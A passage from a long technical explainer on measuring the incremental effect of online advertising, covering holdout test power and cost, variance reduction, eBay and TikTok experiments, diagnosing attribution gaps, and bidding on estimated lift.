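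| Returns to tell apart | Experiments with at least about a 90% chance of doing so |
|---|---|
| −100% and 0% | 10 of 25 |
| 0% and 50% | 3 of 25 |
| 0% and 10% | none |

The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. For financial firms, it would have had to be 1,241 times larger, because almost no one opens an account and each customer who does is worth about $1,000.

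Returns are also harder to detect for larger companies, because the same return on the same ad is a smaller percentage of their sales. Lewis and Rao illustrate this with a Super Bowl ad shown to a random half of the audience. They estimate that a company needs annual revenue of at least 2.08 billion dollars to afford the ad, but that at a 50% margin it could detect a 5% return only if its revenue were below 1.73 billion, so no company could do both.

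Counting buyers instead of dollars reduces the noise but misses any effect on how much each buyer spends. Lewis and Rao also caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, where a successful campaign can raise sales by a much larger percentage.

Their experiments date from 2007 to 2011. Facebook's experiments from late 2019 and early 2020 were not small either, but Gordon and colleagues calculate that only 75% of them had at least a 50% chance of detecting a 10% lift over the baseline. The median lift in purchases was 6%.

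### What the test costs

The most visible cost of a holdout is forgone sales, but the shop also saves the price of the ads. Holding out 14,000 loyal customers loses 140 sales, worth 5,600 dollars in gross profit, but saves 29,400 dollars in advertising, so the shop comes out 23,800 dollars ahead. Holding out 550 browsers loses 22 sales, worth 880 dollars, and saves 440 dollars, so the shop loses 440 dollars. If the shop cuts its ad budget to match the smaller audience, a holdout costs it money only when the ads are profitable.

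Delay can matter more. If the shop reaches 10,000 new loyal customers a week, an even split takes about five weeks and a 10% holdout takes 14. Meanwhile, the shop keeps paying for ads that may not work, and the optimizer keeps changing whom it targets.

Lewis and Rao show that running the test for another week on the same people makes the result less precise if the ads' effect in that week is less than half the average effect in the weeks before. If the ads raised sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, a third week would make the result more precise only if the effect that week were above 1.75%. But stopping early can miss late purchases. Google's *Set up Conversion Lift based on users* warns that tests shorter than 14 days can show up to 17% less absolute lift when people take a long time to buy.

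Holdout tests also take engineering work. Google's tests can't use offline sales matched only to ad clicks, because held-out people have no ad to click. The advertiser must send scrambled customer details, such as email addresses, so Google can match purchases in both groups. If an advertiser records website and app purchases under the same heading, Google discards all of that data. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) concludes that these engineering and opportunity costs keep advertisers from testing every campaign or audience. Google says most advertisers who run lift tests do so once or twice a year.

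A small test can also lead a company to expand its advertising because of an estimate that is mostly luck. In Lewis and Rao's representative campaign, a test with 200,000 people would miss the 25% return 74% of the time. When it did find a significant effect, it would exaggerate it, because an estimate would have to be at least 55 cents per person, a return of about 97%, to pass their threshold.

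### Getting more from the same people

Past purchases explain some of the differences in what people buy during a test, and removing those differences makes the lift easier to see. A common method, called CUPED (Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data), replaces each person's outcome *Y* with

$$Y-\theta\,(X-\bar X),$$

where *X* is what the person spent before the test, *X̄* is the average, and θ is the slope of the line that best predicts *Y* from *X*. If the correlation between *X* and *Y* is ρ, the variance falls by a fraction ρ². *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* (2026), which draws on 50 trials, equates a percentage cut in variance with the same percentage cut in the sample required.

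Lewis and Rao found that adjusting for past sales removed as much as 40% of the variance. Removing half the variance would narrow the confidence interval by only 29%, the same as doubling the sample. Making the interval ten times narrower would require removing 99% of the variance.

The gain can be much smaller when the outcome is whether someone buys. *Quantifying and calibrating precision gain from covariate adjustment in clinical trials* (2026) uses a standard result to split the variance of a yes-or-no outcome into two parts:

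$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\{p(X)\}}_{\text{differences between people}}+\underbrace{E\{p(X)(1-p(X))\}}_{\text{chance for each person}}$$

Here *p*(*X*) is the probability of buying for someone with characteristics *X*. Adjustment can remove only the first part. Suppose half the loyal customers have a 10% chance of buying and half have a 30% chance, and the shop knows which half each customer is in. The two parts are 0.01 and 0.15, so adjustment removes only about 6% of the variance. The shop would still need about 24,000 people per group.

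The prediction used for adjustment can be wrong, since random assignment makes past purchases similar in both groups, but the ads must not have been able to affect *X*. If the shop adjusted for site visits during the test, it could remove part of the effect it was trying to measure. A flexible prediction model can also overfit, which makes the result look more precise than it is. Pankratev and Arora (2026), in *CUPED on Steroids*, guard against this by splitting the data, as in double machine learning, and derive a limit on how much any such adjustment can achieve.

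Ghost ads often help more because they avoid the dilution described in the previous section. In that section's hypothetical test, comparing everyone as assigned would take about 178,000 people per group. If the platform can identify the tenth of people the ads would have reached, about 38,000 per group is enough.

*When Less Is More* reports a similar step in a test with 3 million Yahoo users. The researchers used control ads to identify and drop the half of the sales data that the ads could not have affected. This made the estimate 31% more precise, the same gain as expanding the test to 5.3 million people. The comparison is valid only if the platform identifies people the same way in both groups.

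### Combining tests and regions

A company with many campaigns can estimate their average return much more precisely than the return on any one of them. *Multibrand geographic experiments* (2016) finds that the standard error for the average of 30 brands is roughly 5.5 (√30) times smaller than for a single brand. But the average could hide a brand whose optimizer mostly finds people who would have bought anyway. Lewis and Rao think that some firms could learn the average return on their advertising from repeated $500,000 experiments, but would learn little more about a particular campaign.

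*Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* proposes randomly holding out part of every audience and training a model on the results to predict lift for individuals. This spreads the setup cost over many tests. The predictions for a new campaign are reliable only if people respond to it much as similar people responded to earlier ones.

Regional tests can be costly even for very large companies. Lewis and Rao put the cost of a regional eBay experiment, which tested search ads for terms that did not include the company's name, in the tens of millions of dollars. The estimated return was −68%, but the 95% confidence interval extended to 16%, so eBay could not rule out that the ads were profitable.

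In September 2026, Google released Meridian GeoX, a tool for designing regional tests. It sorts regions into balanced groups and compares several treatments with one shared set of control regions, so testing three treatments takes four sets of regions instead of six. But a bad month in the shared control regions makes all three treatments look better than they are. Google says the design saves large advertisers more than 31% of their budget compared with other open-source tools. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Meridian GeoX exits beta claiming 31% cheaper geo experiments*, points out that Google did not disclose the sample size, the test period or the tools it compared against.

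### Platform minimums and Google's Bayesian estimates

Google cut its minimum budget for a lift test from about $100,000 to $5,000, according to Search Engine Land's *Google makes incrementality testing easier, cheaper, and faster*. PPC Land dates the change to May 2025. Google's current instructions for user-based tests also require at least 1,000 observed conversions. Google's *Set up Conversion Lift measurement*, which also covers ads bought through its Display & Video 360 platform, recommends at least 1,000 conversions in one place and at least 3,000 in another. It limits tests to between 7 and 56 days.

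Other platforms publish less. TikTok's *About Conversion Lift Study* (2025) mentions a minimum spend but gives no figure, and TikTok staff help set up each test. Meta's *Lift Study* (2024) describes access as limited and directs advertisers to their Meta representative.

A test can meet a minimum and still be uninformative. If purchases are rare and the groups are equal in size, a test with 1,000 total purchases has 80% power only for a lift of about 19% of the baseline or more. With 3,000 purchases, the smallest such lift is about 11%. Detecting the 6% median lift that Gordon and colleagues found would take about 9,300 purchases.

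Google could lower its minimum because it changed its statistical methods. In 2025 it began moving its tests to Bayesian methods, which combine the new data with a prior, a range of lifts considered plausible before the test. Google's *About Bayesian methodology in Conversion Lift* explains that the prior comes from past campaigns and accounts for the type of campaign and product. The result is an 80% credible interval, which has an 80% chance of containing the true lift if the prior is sound.

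In an invented example, the prior from past campaigns is a lift of 6% of the baseline, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a new test finds 10%, with a standard error of 8 points. A Bayesian estimate weights the prior and the test by one over their variances, which gives the prior 80% of the weight and the test 20%. The combined estimate is 6.8%, with an 80% interval of about 2.2% to 11.4%, compared with about −0.3% to 20.3% for the test alone.

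If the test had found no lift, the combined estimate would still be 4.8%, with a 91% probability that the ads had raised conversions. This is a serious problem for a shop that suspects its optimizer has recently shifted toward people who would have bought anyway, because the prior would describe how the ads performed before the shift. Google says its results rely primarily on data from the test itself, so its priors are probably weaker than the one in this example, but it doesn't say how much weight they get. The shop should ask for the number of people and conversions in each group, so it can calculate the lift without the prior.

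Google also shows results in its reporting tab only if the test recorded at least 150 conversions in the group with ads and 65 in the holdout. The "certainty of lift", the probability that the ads raised conversions, must also be above 50%, so an advertiser whose ads had no effect or drove people away may see no result.

### When the information is worth its price

A company that only has to choose between running ads and stopping them may not need a statistically significant result. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, point out that when two options earn nearly the same profit, choosing the worse one costs little. They calculate the group size that maximizes total profit during the test and afterward:

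$$n^*=\frac{r}{4}\left(\sqrt{4N+9r^2}-3r\right),\qquad r=\frac{s}{\sigma}$$

Here *N* is the number of customers the decision affects, *s* is the standard deviation of profit per customer, and σ is the company's uncertainty about the average profit under each option. A larger σ means the options probably differ more, so a smaller test is enough to find the better one.

Feit and Berman recommend 11,391 people per group for an audience of 1 million, using sales data from five of Lewis and Rao's experiments. A conventional test would need about 4.8 million. But Feit and Berman had no data on the ads' effects, so they based σ on how much average sales differed between experiments. That estimate implies that ads typically change sales by about 5 dollars per person, far more than the 35 cents in Lewis and Rao's representative campaign. If 35 cents is the typical change, the same formula recommends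 about 103,000 people per group, which is nine times as many but still far below 4.8 million.

Their analysis of a retailer's mail-order catalogs has a firmer basis because it uses results from 30 earlier holdouts. They expected about 23% of mailings to lose money. For a list of 100,000 customers, they recommend mailing the catalog to 1,884 people and holding out 588 before deciding whether to mail the rest. The holdout is small partly because mailing the catalog is usually profitable.

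By the same reasoning, an advertiser should run the test if it expects to save or earn more by changing its decision about future spending than the test costs in forgone profit, staff and engineering time, and delay.

Suppose the shop plans to advertise to another 100,000 loyal customers. It thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the lift is 1 point, which loses 1.70 dollars per person, and a two-in-three chance that it is 8 points, which earns 1.10 dollars. Without a test, the shop should keep advertising, for an expected profit of about 17 cents per person. If it knew the lift, it could stop in the bad case and save 1.70 dollars per person, so knowing the lift is worth about 57,000 dollars on average. A test with 1,400 people per group would usually lead to the right choice, so it is worth nearly 55,000 dollars. Withholding ads from the holdout group forgoes at most 1,540 dollars in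 profit, so the shop should run the test unless setup and delay would cost more than about 53,000 dollars. If it planned to reach only 2,000 more people, even knowing the lift exactly would be worth about 1,100 dollars, and the shop should probably decide without a test.

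## Interpreting the gap between attributed and caused results

After a holdout, the shop can compare the conversions that the platform credited to its ads with the conversions that the ads caused. The shop can't tell from the size of the gap alone what produced it. An optimizer that targets people who were already going to buy can produce the same gap as a tracking tag that counts orders twice, but the two problems need different fixes. Researchers at eBay and TikTok have published detailed accounts of such gaps.

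### eBay's ads on its own name

eBay used to buy search ads on its own name, so someone who searched for "ebay shoes" saw a paid link to eBay as well as the free one. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, examined whether these ads brought in anyone who would not have come anyway. All three worked for eBay when they did the research. In March 2012, the company stopped buying the ads on Yahoo and on MSN, Microsoft's search service, but kept buying them on Google.

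Clicks from MSN to eBay fell by 5.6% after eBay stopped its ads there. Much of the drop was probably seasonal. The researchers used traffic from the other search engines as a comparison and estimated that stopping the ads reduced clicks by only 0.5%, because people who wanted eBay clicked the free link instead. The standard error was 1.8 percentage points, so the true loss could have been as high as 4%. When eBay stopped its ads on Google that July, clicks from Google fell by 3%, but this test had no comparison group.

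Neither test randomly assigned anyone, and both counted clicks rather than sales. The *Supplement to “Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness”* (2015) describes a better test from January 2013, in which eBay stopped its brand ads in 8 of the 16 German states, chosen at random. The estimated effect of the ads on sales was −0.1%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. Dana, in the first section, also searched for the shop's name and clicked a paid link before buying.

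### eBay's other search ads

eBay also bought ads on more than 100 million other search terms, such as "cell phone" and "used gibson les paul". These ads had a better chance of causing sales, since someone looking for a guitar might not think of eBay.

To test the ads, the researchers used the 210 regions into which the ratings company Nielsen divides the United States. They picked 133 at random, split these into two groups with similar past sales, and flipped a coin to decide which group would go without ads. eBay then stopped the ads in that group's 68 regions for 60 days and kept them running in the other 142.

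eBay credited an ad with any purchase within 24 hours of a click on it. In the regions without ads, credited sales fell by more than 72%. They did not fall to zero because eBay and Google sometimes placed people in the wrong region. Total sales hardly changed. The researchers estimated that the ads raised them by 0.66%, with a standard error of 0.55 points.

They also calculated what eBay would have concluded without an experiment. Before the test, regions and days with 10% more ad spending had about 9% more revenue, or 1.3% more after adjusting for region and date. The table converts these results into returns on investment, where 0% is again break-even.

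| Method | Estimated return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing revenue with spending | 4,173% | 4,139% to 4,205% |
| The same, adjusted for region and date | 1,632% | 697% to 2,265% |
| Regional experiment | −63% | −124% to −3% |

The adjusted comparison implies that each dollar of advertising brought in about 17 dollars, while the experiment implies 37 cents. eBay paid for each click, so its spending rose whenever more people were searching for things to buy, whether or not the ads influenced them. The narrow interval around 4,173% reflects only random error, not the method's bias.

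The experimental return is less certain than its interval suggests. eBay would not release its internal figures, so Blake and colleagues used public ones, including ad spending of $51 million a year, scaled up from a reported monthly amount. If eBay had spent 3% less than that, the interval would have reached break-even. Lewis and Rao, describing what appears to be the same experiment, gave an interval that extended to 16%. But a version of the analysis in dollars, which appears to use the regions' own revenue and costs, gave a return of −80% and also excluded break-even. The ads probably lost money in the short term, but the evidence is less decisive than the contrast with 4,173% suggests.

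The choice of outcome also mattered, because an advertiser that counted incremental clicks would have thought the ads were working. Google's researchers had reported that 89% of clicks on search ads were incremental. In eBay's test, too, free links did not replace most of the lost clicks, yet sales held up. One explanation is that a shopper may go back and forth between Google and eBay several times before buying, so eBay can lose clicks without losing the customer. When the researchers in the eBay test counted visits instead, a 1% drop in visits from ads led to a 0.5% rise in visits from free search results and a 0.23% rise in direct visits.

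### New and frequent buyers at eBay

The average effect was small, but it differed between groups of customers. The ads increased the number of new users and raised purchases among people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. They had no detectable effect on people who had bought three or more times. The effect was also larger among people who had not bought anything for a long time.

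Blake and colleagues conclude that the ads worked by informing people that eBay sold what they wanted, which frequent customers already knew. These customers still clicked on ads and accounted for most of the advertising cost. Even people who bought more than 50 times a year made about 4% of their purchases after clicking an ad. An optimizer that favored likely buyers would have done badly because the ads did not influence the people who were most likely to buy without them.

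The researchers expect similar results for other well-known brands, but warn that their findings may not apply to little-known small or new companies. The brand-keyword result also depends on having a prominent free link. A company whose link sits further down the page, or whose rivals advertise on its name, might lose more customers by stopping its ads. eBay saw no new bidding by rivals on its name after it stopped its ads. The tests measured only short-term sales, so the estimates would understate the value of a new customer who kept returning for years.

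### TikTok's experiments on its own advertising

TikTok buys ads through several channels to attract new users. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of new users that TikTok's attribution system credited to those ads with the number that experiments showed had joined because of them. The researchers, all TikTok employees, used 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets. They withheld most of the raw figures as commercially sensitive but published eight results that they describe as representative.

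In those eight results, attribution exceeded the measured lift by 179% to 334%. An excess of 179% means the system credited 2.79 new users for every one the ads brought in. The other 1.79 would have joined anyway, so the non-incremental share is 1.79 ÷ 2.79, or 64%. The table shows this share and the errors of two methods TikTok used to correct its figures. A positive error means the method overestimated the lift.

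| Market and channel | Round | Excess of attribution over lift | Non-incremental share | Error of device model | Error of daily correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, channel 1 | 1 | 214% | 68% | 58% | −2% |
| A, channel 1 | 2 | 179% | 64% | 46% | −7% |
| A, channel 2 | 1 | 200% | 67% | −63% | 3% |
| A, channel 2 | 2 | 225% | 69% | −64% | −4% |
| B, channel 1 | 1 | 214% | 68% | 11% | 10% |
| B, channel 1 | 2 | 224% | 69% | 33% | −4% |
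| B, channel 2 | 1 | 334% | 77% | −63% | 7% |
| B, channel 2 | 2 | 259% | 72% | −75% | 3% |

The device model estimates how likely each device's user was to join without an ad, but it does not use the experiments to set the overall scale. Its estimates are off by large amounts, and some are too high and others too low.

### How the daily correction works

TikTok sets budgets every day but can't run experiments in every channel every day. Its daily correction uses past experiments to estimate the lift on days without one:

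1. Analysts discard experiments that had too few users or technical faults, and adjust the rest for people who would have joined soon anyway.
2. They train a model to predict each channel's daily lift from information that is always available, such as signs of how many people are joining without ads, the time of year, and how heavily TikTok is advertising. The training method gives less weight to extreme days.
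3. Each day, the model predicts the lift in each channel. The system subtracts this from the attributed total to estimate how many of the credited users would have joined anyway.
4. A separate step divides those users among the channel's campaigns, devices and ad placements.

Suppose a channel has 1,000 attributed new users and the model predicts a lift of 300, so the system has to remove 700. If the channel has two campaigns, credited with 600 and 400 users, and the first scores three times as high for likely non-incremental users, the system removes 525 from the first and 175 from the second, leaving 75 and 225. The scores do not come from experiments on individual campaigns, so the split could be wrong even if the total of 300 is right. Li and colleagues caution against reading these smaller figures as measured effects.

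The researchers tested each version of the model on experiments later than its training data. On average, the correction cut the error of raw attribution by 91%, compared with 69% for the device model. Half of the correction's errors fell between −8% and 7%, but the researchers do not report the largest error.

A much simpler correction might also have worked fairly well. In the first round, market A's first channel had 3.14 attributed users for each one that the ads caused. Dividing the second round's attributed total by 3.14 would have given an estimate 11% below the measured lift. Doing the same for all four channels in the table gives errors of 3% to 17%, averaging 10%, compared with an average of 4.5% for the daily correction. Most of the improvement seems to have come from running an experiment at all, though four cases are too few to judge how much the model adds.

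The model could also become inaccurate if a new product or a market change altered the relationship between lift and the signs the model relies on. Only further experiments would reveal this, so the correction reduces the need for experiments but does not eliminate it.

After TikTok's teams began using the corrected figures to move budgets, the overall non-incremental share fell by about 15 percentage points. The correction may have caused this, but TikTok did not randomize which markets used it, so seasonal changes or other changes in its advertising could also explain the drop. A lower share also doesn't necessarily mean more new users. If the ads caused 300 sign-ups both before and after the change, cutting attributed sign-ups from 1,000 to 667 would reduce the share from 70% to 55% and might save money, but it would not bring in more users.

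### Finding the cause of a gap

Suppose a platform credits a shop's ads with 1,000 conversions, but an equal-sized holdout shows that they caused only 300. The shop should start with its own records, because checking them is cheap and doesn't require another experiment. In this invented example, the checks explain more than half of the gap:

| Check | Result | Credited conversions left |
|---|---|---|
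| Match conversions to order numbers | 80 are duplicates | 920 |
| Match orders to payments | 60 are fake | 860 |
| Compare purchases in the two groups over time | No lift after the first week, when the rule credited 300 conversions | 560 |

Since the ads caused only 300 sales, at least 260 of the remaining 560 would have happened anyway.

An order can be counted twice when a website and an app both report it, or when two platforms both claim it. Neither platform's report would show the second kind of double counting, so the shop has to combine the reports. If the shop had 1,000 orders and two platforms each claimed 700 of them, their claims must overlap on at least 400 orders.

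Fraud can involve fake customers or fake clicks. Software can fill in sign-up forms or place orders that no one pays for, and payment records usually expose these. The shop should remove such orders from both groups before calculating the lift, because software that converts only after clicking an ad raises the measured lift as well as attributed conversions. Fake clicks are harder to find because the purchases are real. A dishonest publisher can generate clicks in the names of many people, hoping that some will soon buy and a last-click rule will credit it with the sales. Randomly withholding that publisher's ads would show that they cause few sales, but the same test could give the same result for an honest campaign aimed at regular customers. The click log can help distinguish the two, for instance if it shows thousands of clicks that led to no page views.

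If the shop suspects that its credit window is too long, it can use the holdout to check whether the ads caused the later conversions. Recounting with a shorter window would lower the total without showing whether the ads caused the conversions left out. In the example, the rule credits conversions for 30 days after an ad, but the two groups buy at the same rate after the first week. The last three weeks therefore add 300 credited conversions but no net sales.

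Next, the shop can check whether the optimizer favors likely buyers. If the platform logs ghost ads, the shop can compare held-out people who would have seen its ads with those who would not. If 5% of the first group and 1% of the second made a purchase, that would show that the optimizer is choosing people who are more likely to buy even without the ads. To test whether that is a mistake, the shop could run a second campaign with a broader audience and its own holdout, much as Wernerfelt and colleagues compared two ways of optimizing ads at Meta. The broader campaign might cause more sales for the same money, or it might reach many people who have no interest in the product.

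When ads bring forward purchases that people would have made later anyway, both the attribution report and the holdout can be too favorable. To detect this, the shop has to stop the ads for everyone and keep counting purchases in both groups. TikTok adjusts its experiments using results from after the numbers settle, if it has them, and otherwise applies a preset correction, which is assumed rather than measured.

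### An alleged error in the definition of revenue

The platform can also count the right orders but assign them the wrong value. Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager, alleged in a 2025 complaint to a London employment tribunal that Meta did this with Shops ads, which promoted products people could buy without leaving Facebook or Instagram.

According to PPC Land, which relied on Adweek's report on the documents, the complaint says that Meta included shipping fees and taxes in the sales figures for Shops ads but not for its standard ads. Meta's data scientists allegedly found in early 2024 that this had inflated the return on ad spend by 17% to 19%. Without the extra amounts, the complaint says, Shops ads performed no better than standard ones and the team had missed its main target. It also alleges that Meta subsidized bids for Shops ads by up to 100%, which would have made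 comparisons with other ads misleading even if the revenue figures had been right.

Meta denies the allegations, and in a statement quoted in Mumbrella's *‘A crack in the wall’* it called claims about the integrity of its advertising practices "without merit". Purkayastha asked the tribunal to reinstate him until it decided his case. The Employment Tribunals' judgment in *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited & others* (2025) dismissed that application on August 20, 2025, but it gives no reasons and makes no finding about the ads. No later ruling appears to have been published.

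This kind of error would inflate the incremental return on ad spend, even in a perfectly designed holdout, but it would not change the non-incremental share, which compares numbers of conversions. Suppose a shop needs a return above 2 to make a profit and its ads have an incremental return of 1.75. Overstating the value of each sale by 18% would raise the reported return to about 2.07, and the shop would keep paying for ads that lose money.

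A shop can check for this by comparing the value the platform records for each order with the amount it received, excluding tax and shipping. It may not be able to fix the problem itself. Andrew Hughes, founder of the marketing company Louder, told Mumbrella that Shops ads may have taken the order values automatically from the shop's sales software. An 18% overstatement is too small to explain results like TikTok's, where attributed conversions were about three to four times the number the ads caused.

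### When attribution misses sales

Attribution can also miss sales that the ads caused. Someone may see an ad on a phone and then buy on a laptop, in a physical shop, or after the credit window closes. Another platform may get the credit because it showed the last ad. The non-incremental share is then negative, as in the Yahoo test, where it was −44% for Advertiser 1's value-based bidding.

The shop can find the missing sales by comparing how people in the two groups reached its site. Suppose the holdout makes 1,000 purchases, 600 by typing in the shop's address and 400 through free search results. A group of the same size with ads makes 200 purchases by clicking an ad, 650 by typing in the address and 400 through free search results. The ads caused 250 sales, including 50 that the platform did not credit to them. If the ads had only diverted people who were already coming, as eBay's brand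 ads did, purchases through the other routes would have fallen.

Both kinds of error can occur in the same campaign and cancel out. The non-incremental share would then be zero, even if the optimizer had learned to target the wrong people.

A negative share can also be due to chance. Li and colleagues treat negative estimates as a sign that TikTok should investigate, and allow its teams to limit them in reports. Replacing every negative estimate with zero would make the average share too high, because it would remove random errors in only one direction.

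### What an interval that includes zero can show

The 95% confidence interval for eBay's regional experiment ran from a 0.4% fall in sales to a 1.7% rise. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment did not show that the ads had any effect, but it also could not rule out a rise of 1.7%, which would have been worth nearly $50 million a year in revenue.

The interval was still useful because the ads had to raise sales by about 1.8% to pay for themselves, and the top of the interval was just below that. This is why the interval for the lift includes zero while the interval for the return excludes break-even. The German brand-keyword test was less informative. Its interval ran from about −2.2% to 1.9%, and without a spending figure for Germany, the researchers could not calculate whether a 1.9% gain would have covered the cost of the ads.

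A wide interval for lift also makes the non-incremental share uncertain. In the example with 1,000 credited conversions, suppose the estimate of 300 caused conversions had a standard error of 200. The 95% interval would run from −92 to 692, so the share could range from 31% to 109%. A share above 100% would mean the ads reduced sales. TikTok's published results do not include intervals, so some of the variation between 64% and 77% may be chance.

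The shop should compare the interval with both zero and the lift it needs to break even. If it needs 2 percentage points and the interval runs from −0.5 to 1.5, it should stop the ads, even though they may have some effect. If the interval runs from −1 to 5, the ads could be useless or very profitable, so the test had too little power to answer the question. The shop should not treat that result as evidence that the optimizer has failed.

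## Changing the optimizer's reward after the test

A shop that learns its ads cause too few sales can spend less on them, scale down the conversions the platform credits to them, or train the optimizer on lift. Spending less is simplest, but it can make things worse if the optimizer decides which ads to drop.

### Spending less and scaling down the credit

Suppose the shop shows 10,000 ads, half to loyal customers and half to browsers. As before, the ads raise the conversion rate from 20% to 21% among loyal customers and from 4% to 8% among browsers. The shop pays 10 dollars per credited conversion and earns 40 dollars in gross profit on each sale. It is losing money on the ads, so it halves their number. An optimizer that ranks people by conversion rate then shows ads only to the loyal customers.

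| | All 10,000 ads | 5,000 ads, chosen by the optimizer | 5,000 ads, all to browsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited conversions | 1,450 | 1,050 | 400 |
| Incremental conversions | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| Cost of the ads | 14,500 dollars | 10,500 dollars | 4,000 dollars |
| Gross profit on incremental conversions | 10,000 dollars | 2,000 dollars | 8,000 dollars |
| Net result | −4,500 dollars | −8,500 dollars | +4,000 dollars |

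Halving the campaign nearly doubles the loss. Stopping it would end the loss, but the shop would also give up the profit it could make from browsers.

Alternatively, the shop could multiply every credited conversion by 250 ÷ 1,450, or about 0.17, so that its reported total matches the test. This also lowers the optimizer's bids, but by the same proportion for both groups, so it still bids more for loyal customers.

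A multiplier that suits one campaign may not suit another either. In the 2026 version of *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation*, Gordon and colleagues compare last-click conversions within seven days with the results of experiments at Meta. Last-click counts overstated the number of conversions that ads caused per dollar by a factor of 1.33 on average, but by 1.2 in e-commerce and 2.0 in travel.

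Meta's *Building a suite of truth*, a guide for advertisers, reports an error in the opposite direction. Using 307 studies by 54 advertisers, Meta calculates that the median advertiser's attribution model credited other channels with 31% of the conversions that Meta's ads had caused, so it recommends a multiplier of at least 1.45. Both findings can be true, because Gordon and colleagues used Meta's own click counts, while Meta examined advertisers' models, in which several companies compete for credit.

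A shop that knows the lift in each group can use a separate multiplier for each. Lewis and Wong suggest this for advertisers whose bidding software is a "black box" that they can't alter. The advertiser reports each conversion to the software as a fraction, called the incrementality share:

$$\text{incrementality share}=\frac{\text{lift}}{\text{baseline rate}+\text{lift}}$$

The share is 1/21 for loyal customers and 1/2 for browsers. The software then learns to predict 0.21 × 1/21 = 0.01 conversions from a loyal customer and 0.08 × 1/2 = 0.04 from a browser, which are the true lifts. It now favors browsers, although no one has changed the software. Lewis and Wong still think it is better to build lift into the bidder, because the company that buys the ads knows details that can improve the estimates.

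### Bidding on estimated lift

Lewis and Wong's own bidder randomly varies its bids, uses that variation to estimate the effect of each ad, and bids that effect multiplied by the profit on a sale.

Suppose the software can bid in 200,000 auctions, each to show an ad to a different person. It bids in a randomly chosen half of them and wins 40% of those, so it shows 40,000 ads. People in that half make 5,400 purchases, and people in the other half make 5,000. The ads caused about 400 purchases, or 0.01 per ad. Comparing the auctions the software won with those it lost would not give this answer, because rivals' bids also depend on how likely people are to buy.

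Statisticians call this an instrumental variables estimate, and the random decision to bid is the instrument. Lewis and Wong calculate it with two regressions. The first uses the random bids to predict how many ads each person sees, and the second uses that predicted number to predict purchases. Only the part of ad exposure that comes from the random bids affects the estimate.

The effect also differs between ads, so the model adds up the contributions of an ad's characteristics. An ad might cause 0.01 sales on its own, 0.03 more if the person is a browser and 0.01 more if the ad is large. The bid is

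$$\text{bid}=m\,v\sum_k \beta_k x_k,$$

where *v* is the value of a sale, *m* is the gross margin, β*ₖ* is the contribution of characteristic *k*, and *xₖ* is 1 if the ad has that characteristic and 0 if it does not. Writing β for the total effect of the ad and *c* for its price, the ad is worth buying if

$$\beta\,m\,v>c,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{c}{\beta}<m\,v.$$

The fraction *c*/β is the cost of one incremental sale. With an 80-dollar order, a 50% margin and an ad of ordinary size, the software bids 0.04 × 0.5 × 80 = 1.60 dollars for a browser and 0.40 dollars for a loyal customer. If rivals bid 1 dollar for everyone, it wins the browsers and loses the loyal customers, the reverse of what happened when it bid on conversion rates. Each extra sale to a browser costs 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 dollars, less than the 40 dollars of profit it brings. An extra sale to a loyal customer would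 have cost 100 dollars. In a first-price auction, the software should bid somewhat less than the formula gives.

The model also allows for effects that fade. In one of Lewis and Wong's examples, an ad adds $10 of sales in total and its effect halves every day, so half of the sales come on the first day and a quarter on the second. The bid depends only on the total, which matters because the software may handle more than 10 billion auctions a day and have less than 10 milliseconds to calculate each bid.

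The main difficulty is that estimates of lift are noisy, so a bidder that follows them closely will often bid too much or too little. Random bidding also costs money when it makes the software skip good ads. Lewis and Wong would randomize mainly where the value of an ad is uncertain. They would also keep using an ordinary predictive model unless the randomized data contradicted it, accepting some bias in return for less random error.

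### Predicting lift from other campaigns

Many advertisers have too few sales to estimate lift for each kind of ad, but a platform can learn from the experiments of all its advertisers. Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) uses each experiment as one training example for a model that predicts lift from facts about the campaign. The platform can then use the model to predict lift for campaigns that had no holdout.

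In the simplest version, the platform predicts what the holdout's conversion rate would have been in a campaign that had no holdout. As an invented example, suppose that across past experiments, the holdout's conversion rate was typically 0.1% plus 0.8 times the rate among people eligible to see the ads. If 2% of the eligible people in a new campaign convert, the platform predicts that 1.7% would have converted without the ads, a lift of 0.3 percentage points.

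The full version of PIE predicts a campaign's incremental conversions per dollar from its settings, such as budget and audience, and its results, including the conversion rate, the share of people who saw the ads, and the number of last-click conversions. An analyst estimating lift from logs can't adjust for last-click conversions, because the ads affect them. PIE can use them because the experiments have already measured the lift, so last-click conversions only have to help predict it.

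Gordon and colleagues tested PIE on 2,226 results from large US experiments at Meta that began between November 2019 and March 2020. These results come from 998 pairs of ad and holdout groups, with each outcome counted separately. They measured accuracy on results the model had not seen, using R², where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than assuming every campaign had the average result.

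| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Seven-day last-click conversions, taken at face value | 0.19 |
| PIE with campaign settings only | 0.35 |
| PIE with settings and the conversion rate | 0.46 |
| PIE with settings, the conversion rate and seven-day last-click conversions | 0.85 |
| PIE with all the information | 0.88 |

Last-click conversions predict lift very well, even though they measure it poorly. The researchers think this is partly because people on social media are usually browsing, so a click followed by a purchase often means the ad had an effect. They warn that the result may not hold for search ads, where people may already intend to buy.

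PIE's advantage over last-click conversions is smaller when an advertiser is deciding whether to continue a campaign. The researchers assumed that an advertiser continues a campaign if its incremental conversions per dollar exceed a threshold, and tried a range of thresholds. PIE led to a different decision from the experiment in 8% to 12% of cases, compared with 12% to 20% for last-click conversions. Last-click counts do fairly well here because they rank campaigns in much the same order as the experiments do. When they lead to a wrong decision, it is usually to continue a campaign that fell below the threshold in the experiment.

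PIE is less accurate for campaigns unlike those it was trained on. The next table compares models that were trained on the same kind of campaign with models that were not.

| Campaigns to predict | R² with similar campaigns in training | R² without them |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers new to the model | 0.87 | 0.72 |
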